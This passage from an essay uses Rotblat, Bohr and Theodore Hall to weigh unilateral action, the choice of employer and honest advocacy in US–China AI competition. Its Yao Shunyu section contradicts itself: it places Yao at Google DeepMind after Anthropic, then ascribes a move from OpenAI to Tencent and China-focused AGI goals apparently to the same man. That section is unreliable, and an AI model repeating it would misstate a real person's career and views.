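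Security officers showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted them, but the officers threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed on Christmas Eve.

The full story of Rotblat's departure may be more complicated. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British partly pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to see their old boss in Paris, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves, and Chadwick had an interest in simplifying matters by removing everyone who wasn't British. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account.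 Rotblat had warned, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), that he was omitting personal matters of some importance. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, still considers Rotblat's departure "no less noble" for being complicated.

Rotblat was right that Germany had no bomb on the way, but he came to doubt his reason for joining. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, says Rotblat realised that deterrence wouldn't have worked, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. Forty years later, Rotblat couldn't rule out doing the same thing again.

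His departure didn't slow the project. But he had joined because of a belief about Germany, and he left when it turned out to be false. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason and stayed. When he asked why, the most common answer was that they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

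#### Niels Bohr tried to persuade the leaders

Niels Bohr, who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the Manhattan Project, thought no country could keep the bomb to itself for long. In a 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt, which he reprinted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

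Bohr wanted America and Britain to approach Stalin before the bomb was finished. All sides would open their laboratories and factories to inspection, and in return they would gain security and a share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. An early offer could pass for friendly advice, while one from a country with a finished bomb would look like coercion. Each government could also learn how sincere the others were by asking what they would concede.

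Bohr took this proposal to Churchill and Roosevelt, who had the authority to act on it. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Churchill spent the meeting bickering with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Roosevelt was more encouraging in August 1944, but in September he and Churchill signed a note, now at the Atomic Archive, in which they rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer says they had misunderstood Bohr, who had wanted them to talk to Stalin, not to tell the world.

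A few days later, Groves and Vannevar Bush, a senior science official, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to reveal the more secret matters, as Bush recorded in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). But Bohr never got through to Roosevelt again.

The arms race that Bohr feared happened. American predictions of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, shocked nearly everyone. So Bohr was wiser than people who counted on a long monopoly. It's much less clear that Stalin would have agreed to openness, and Bohr knew that openness would be out of character for the Soviet government.

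In a November 1945 letter, which the Wilson Center has published, Lavrenti Beria told Stalin that Soviet agents had gone to Denmark to get information about the bomb from Bohr, on the pretext of looking for equipment the Germans had stolen. Beria wrote that Bohr's support for scientific exchange made him a promising target. Bohr's plan had called for openness from both sides, and the Soviet approach to him shows why openness from one side alone would have been risky.

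#### Theodore Hall passed on secrets

Theodore Hall was 19 when he decided that the Soviet Union should know about the atomic bomb. In late 1944 he gave an old Harvard roommate a description of implosion, a new way of setting it off, and the roommate took it to a Soviet officer in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* reports this from a book about the case and quotes a statement Hall gave for the book. He had worried about what America might do with a monopoly on the bomb if there was a depression after the war. He planned "a very limited contact", just to tell the Soviets the project existed.

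Hall's disclosures went further after the war, when, the Nuclear Museum says, he passed on information about the hydrogen bomb from the University of Chicago. His motive is also in some doubt. According to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, the Soviet officer claimed Hall had told him that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. The officer may have exaggerated to please his superiors, but if Hall did say this, he favoured a particular country and wasn't simply against monopolies.

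In ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), the journalist David Lindorff defends Hall by arguing that he and another spy, Klaus Fuchs, ended the American nuclear monopoly and so made mutual deterrence possible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Lindorff may be right. But luck also helped, for instance in the Cuban missile crisis, and some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Hall was also helping to arm one of the most murderous governments of the century, and he couldn't have known at 19 how things would turn out.

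Hall was never charged with atomic espionage, though others were punished for it. Popular Science's *Secrets, Lies & Atomic Spies* describes how he and his wife drove past Sing Sing prison on their way to a dinner in June 1953, the day Julius and Ethel Rosenberg died there in the electric chair.

### The danger of deciding alone

Hall's method would have been dangerous even if his opinion had been right. Suppose ten scientists know a secret, and leaking it would do more harm than good. Each judges independently whether to leak it and has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If any one of them can leak it, the chance that someone will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If at least six had to agree, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the person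 who most overestimates the benefits is likely to decide for everyone.

Real colleagues make many of the same mistakes, so asking them is less of a safeguard than you'd expect from these numbers. But a person who is thinking of acting alone should still ask why others who know the same facts haven't acted. If they all seem to have considered it and decided against it, that is evidence that it's a bad idea. If they are merely afraid, their inaction is much weaker evidence.

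Spying also provoked reactions that the spies may not have wanted. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. An account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says the revelations definitely influenced President Truman's order, about six weeks later, for an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The revelations also hurt people who were trying to reduce secrecy legally. Wellerstein describes repeated attempts by officials at the new Atomic Energy Commission to reform the classification rules, and lists the Fuchs case among the shocks that defeated them. Anyone who leaks secrets to make two countries more equal should consider how the country that loses its lead will react.

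Officials sometimes hide dangers, so a rule against ever acting alone would be too strict. The important difference is between acts that let other people decide and acts that decide for them. Rotblat withdrew only his own work, and Roosevelt could reject Bohr's advice, as he did. But nobody could take back the page Hall handed over. If Ida's laboratory is hiding an accident, she can report it to a regulator or Congress, who can investigate whether she is right. But if she sends the laboratory's best model to China because she thinks the two countries should be equal, no one can correct her mistake.

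### Choosing whom to work for

Every researcher chooses an employer, though most will never have to decide whether to leak a secret. The physicist Yao Shunyu joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. He resigned in September 2025 and moved to Google DeepMind ten days later.

Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, says that about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving Anthropic was that he strongly disagreed with its "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement calling China an "adversarial nation". He thought most people there would disagree with that description too, but he didn't see a way to stay. Most of the other 60 per cent involved confidential information, so he didn't explain it. He added that he had never worked in AI anywhere else and didn't want one laboratory to bias what he knew.

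Yao went to another American-owned laboratory and doesn't say in his post which country should be ahead, so his objection shouldn't be read as support for a Chinese victory. It may be partly personal, since few people like to hear their employer call their native country an enemy. But someone with no ties to China could also object. Calling a nation adversarial applies the label to over a billion people, most of whom have no influence over their government, and a company that dreads a Chinese success may take more risks to prevent one. Anthropic could answer that the Chinese government does threaten others, but it can say so without calling the whole nation adversarial.

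Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, has said that his personal goal is to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to *China may move toward US path on AI* (2026). (Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026), which mentions his move, is about another person with the same name.) Yao doesn't say that such an organisation would be best for humanity, so his remark gives no grounds for accusing him of disguised patriotism. If he wanted a researcher in Nairobi to support it, he would need to give a reason beyond its being his personal goal.

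A researcher like Ida could learn from Rotblat to decide in advance what would make her leave. In the post *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, an effective altruist plans to write down their conditions for leaving any project that raises ethical doubts or will take at least three months of full-time work, and to show the notes to someone trustworthy. Ida might write that she will leave if the government takes over her laboratory and shuts out independent inspectors. Otherwise she may get used to each change and, a year later, be working on a project she would never have joined.

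She may worry that if she leaves, someone less careful will replace her. This is a good reason to stay if she has real influence over safety, such as the power to stop a release. But nearly everyone on a dangerous project can tell themselves that their replacement would be worse, so she should be able to name something she has prevented.

### Whom funders and safety groups say they help

Walter's duty comes from what his foundation has promised its donors. If it asks for donations to help people wherever they live, spending that money to help America for America's sake would break the promise. A foundation that openly exists to strengthen American security can put Americans first without misleading anyone, though it still must not fund serious wrongs to foreigners.

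Open Philanthropy, the largest funder connected with effective altruism, made the broader promise when it described its mission as helping others as much as it could with its resources. Holden Karnofsky, who led it in 2017, wrote that year in *Radical Empathy* that it tries to help populations that many people overlook. One of his examples was the American debate on immigration, which paid far more attention to the wages of people already in the country than to the immigrants themselves. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

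Some safety groups in both countries also describe their purpose without favouring a country. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco says it wants to reduce large-scale risks to society from AI. Concordia AI in Beijing says it wants AI to be safe and in line with global interests. Mission statements are easy to write, and both groups need to stay on reasonable terms with their own governments. Their recommendations in cases where safety would require their country to give something up are better evidence of whom they serve.

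Impartiality doesn't require Walter to spend equal amounts in each country. Suppose he can fund a method for detecting deception in AI systems, which any laboratory could use, or a campaign to secure American dominance in AI. The method could protect people in Peru whoever builds AGI, even if every researcher he pays lives in California. The campaign might help them too, but to show this he would have to defend the claims that American dominance is good for the world and that it is worth the risks of pursuing it.

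Walter may also have good reasons to spend little in China. One participant in ScienceMon's discussion thought that if an American foundation started sending millions of dollars to Chinese safety groups, the Chinese government would see a foreign influence operation and might crack down on the whole field. That could hurt the groups Walter wanted to help. But he should check that this is his actual reason, for example by asking whether he would fund equally useful work by Chinese researchers in Singapore.

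Foreign beneficiaries can't vote Walter out, and most will never hear of his foundation. If it publishes whom each large grant is meant to help and why, outsiders can at least point out when the reasons apply only to Americans.

### Honest arguments about the national interest

People who care about everyone often have to persuade officials whose job is to care about one country. An advocate who wants Congress to require safety tests may say that an accident would kill Americans. If she believes this, she is being honest, even though she would also want the tests if the victims were Peruvian, because honesty doesn't require her to list all her reasons.

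An effective altruist needs to take more care when she argues from beliefs she doesn't share. The philosopher John Rawls called this "reasoning from conjecture" and thought it was legitimate as long as people are sincere and say openly that they don't hold the premises. She could tell a senator that she cares about people everywhere, but that even someone who cares only about Americans should support a treaty. The senator then knows what she wants and can judge the argument for himself.

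Suppose instead that she supports a licensing law because she expects it to delay American AI by a year, but tells the senator only that it will help America beat China. She may believe both things. But if knowing about the delay would make him vote against the law, she has misled him by leaving it out.

Rotblat's cover story shows how a true statement can mislead. His wife was in Poland, and he surely worried about her. But his colleagues would have taken this for his main reason for leaving, so they had no cause to ask whether the work still had a purpose now that Germany had no bomb project. If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves misled people in a similar way, since he had another enemy in mind while scientists had joined to stop Hitler.

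Some arguments about national interest also contradict what the same people say elsewhere. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, criticises those who "want to have it both ways" by dismissing the danger of losing control because AI is just another technology, then rejecting any delay because America must win the race. The essay points out that Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity today. If AI is like that, a delay won't matter much, and if it's so powerful that winning is vital, the danger of losing control matters too.

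Someone could honestly hold a middle position, that AI resembles radar or the stealth bomber, which can help win a war without threatening humanity. The essay acknowledges that such an advantage could change the outcome of a badly timed war. But anyone who believes this should tell officials so, without also claiming that the future of civilisation depends on who is first.

Even an honest appeal to the national interest can do harm if it makes the United States and China more afraid of each other. An advocate who raises money for safety research by warning about China may convince officials that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, and they may then cut safety work whenever it slows America down. She would do better to say that an AI system nobody controls could kill Americans and that inspections would make this less likely. Concordia AI could tell officials in Beijing the same about Chinese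 citizens, and neither she nor Concordia would have to worry if the other country's government read their advice.
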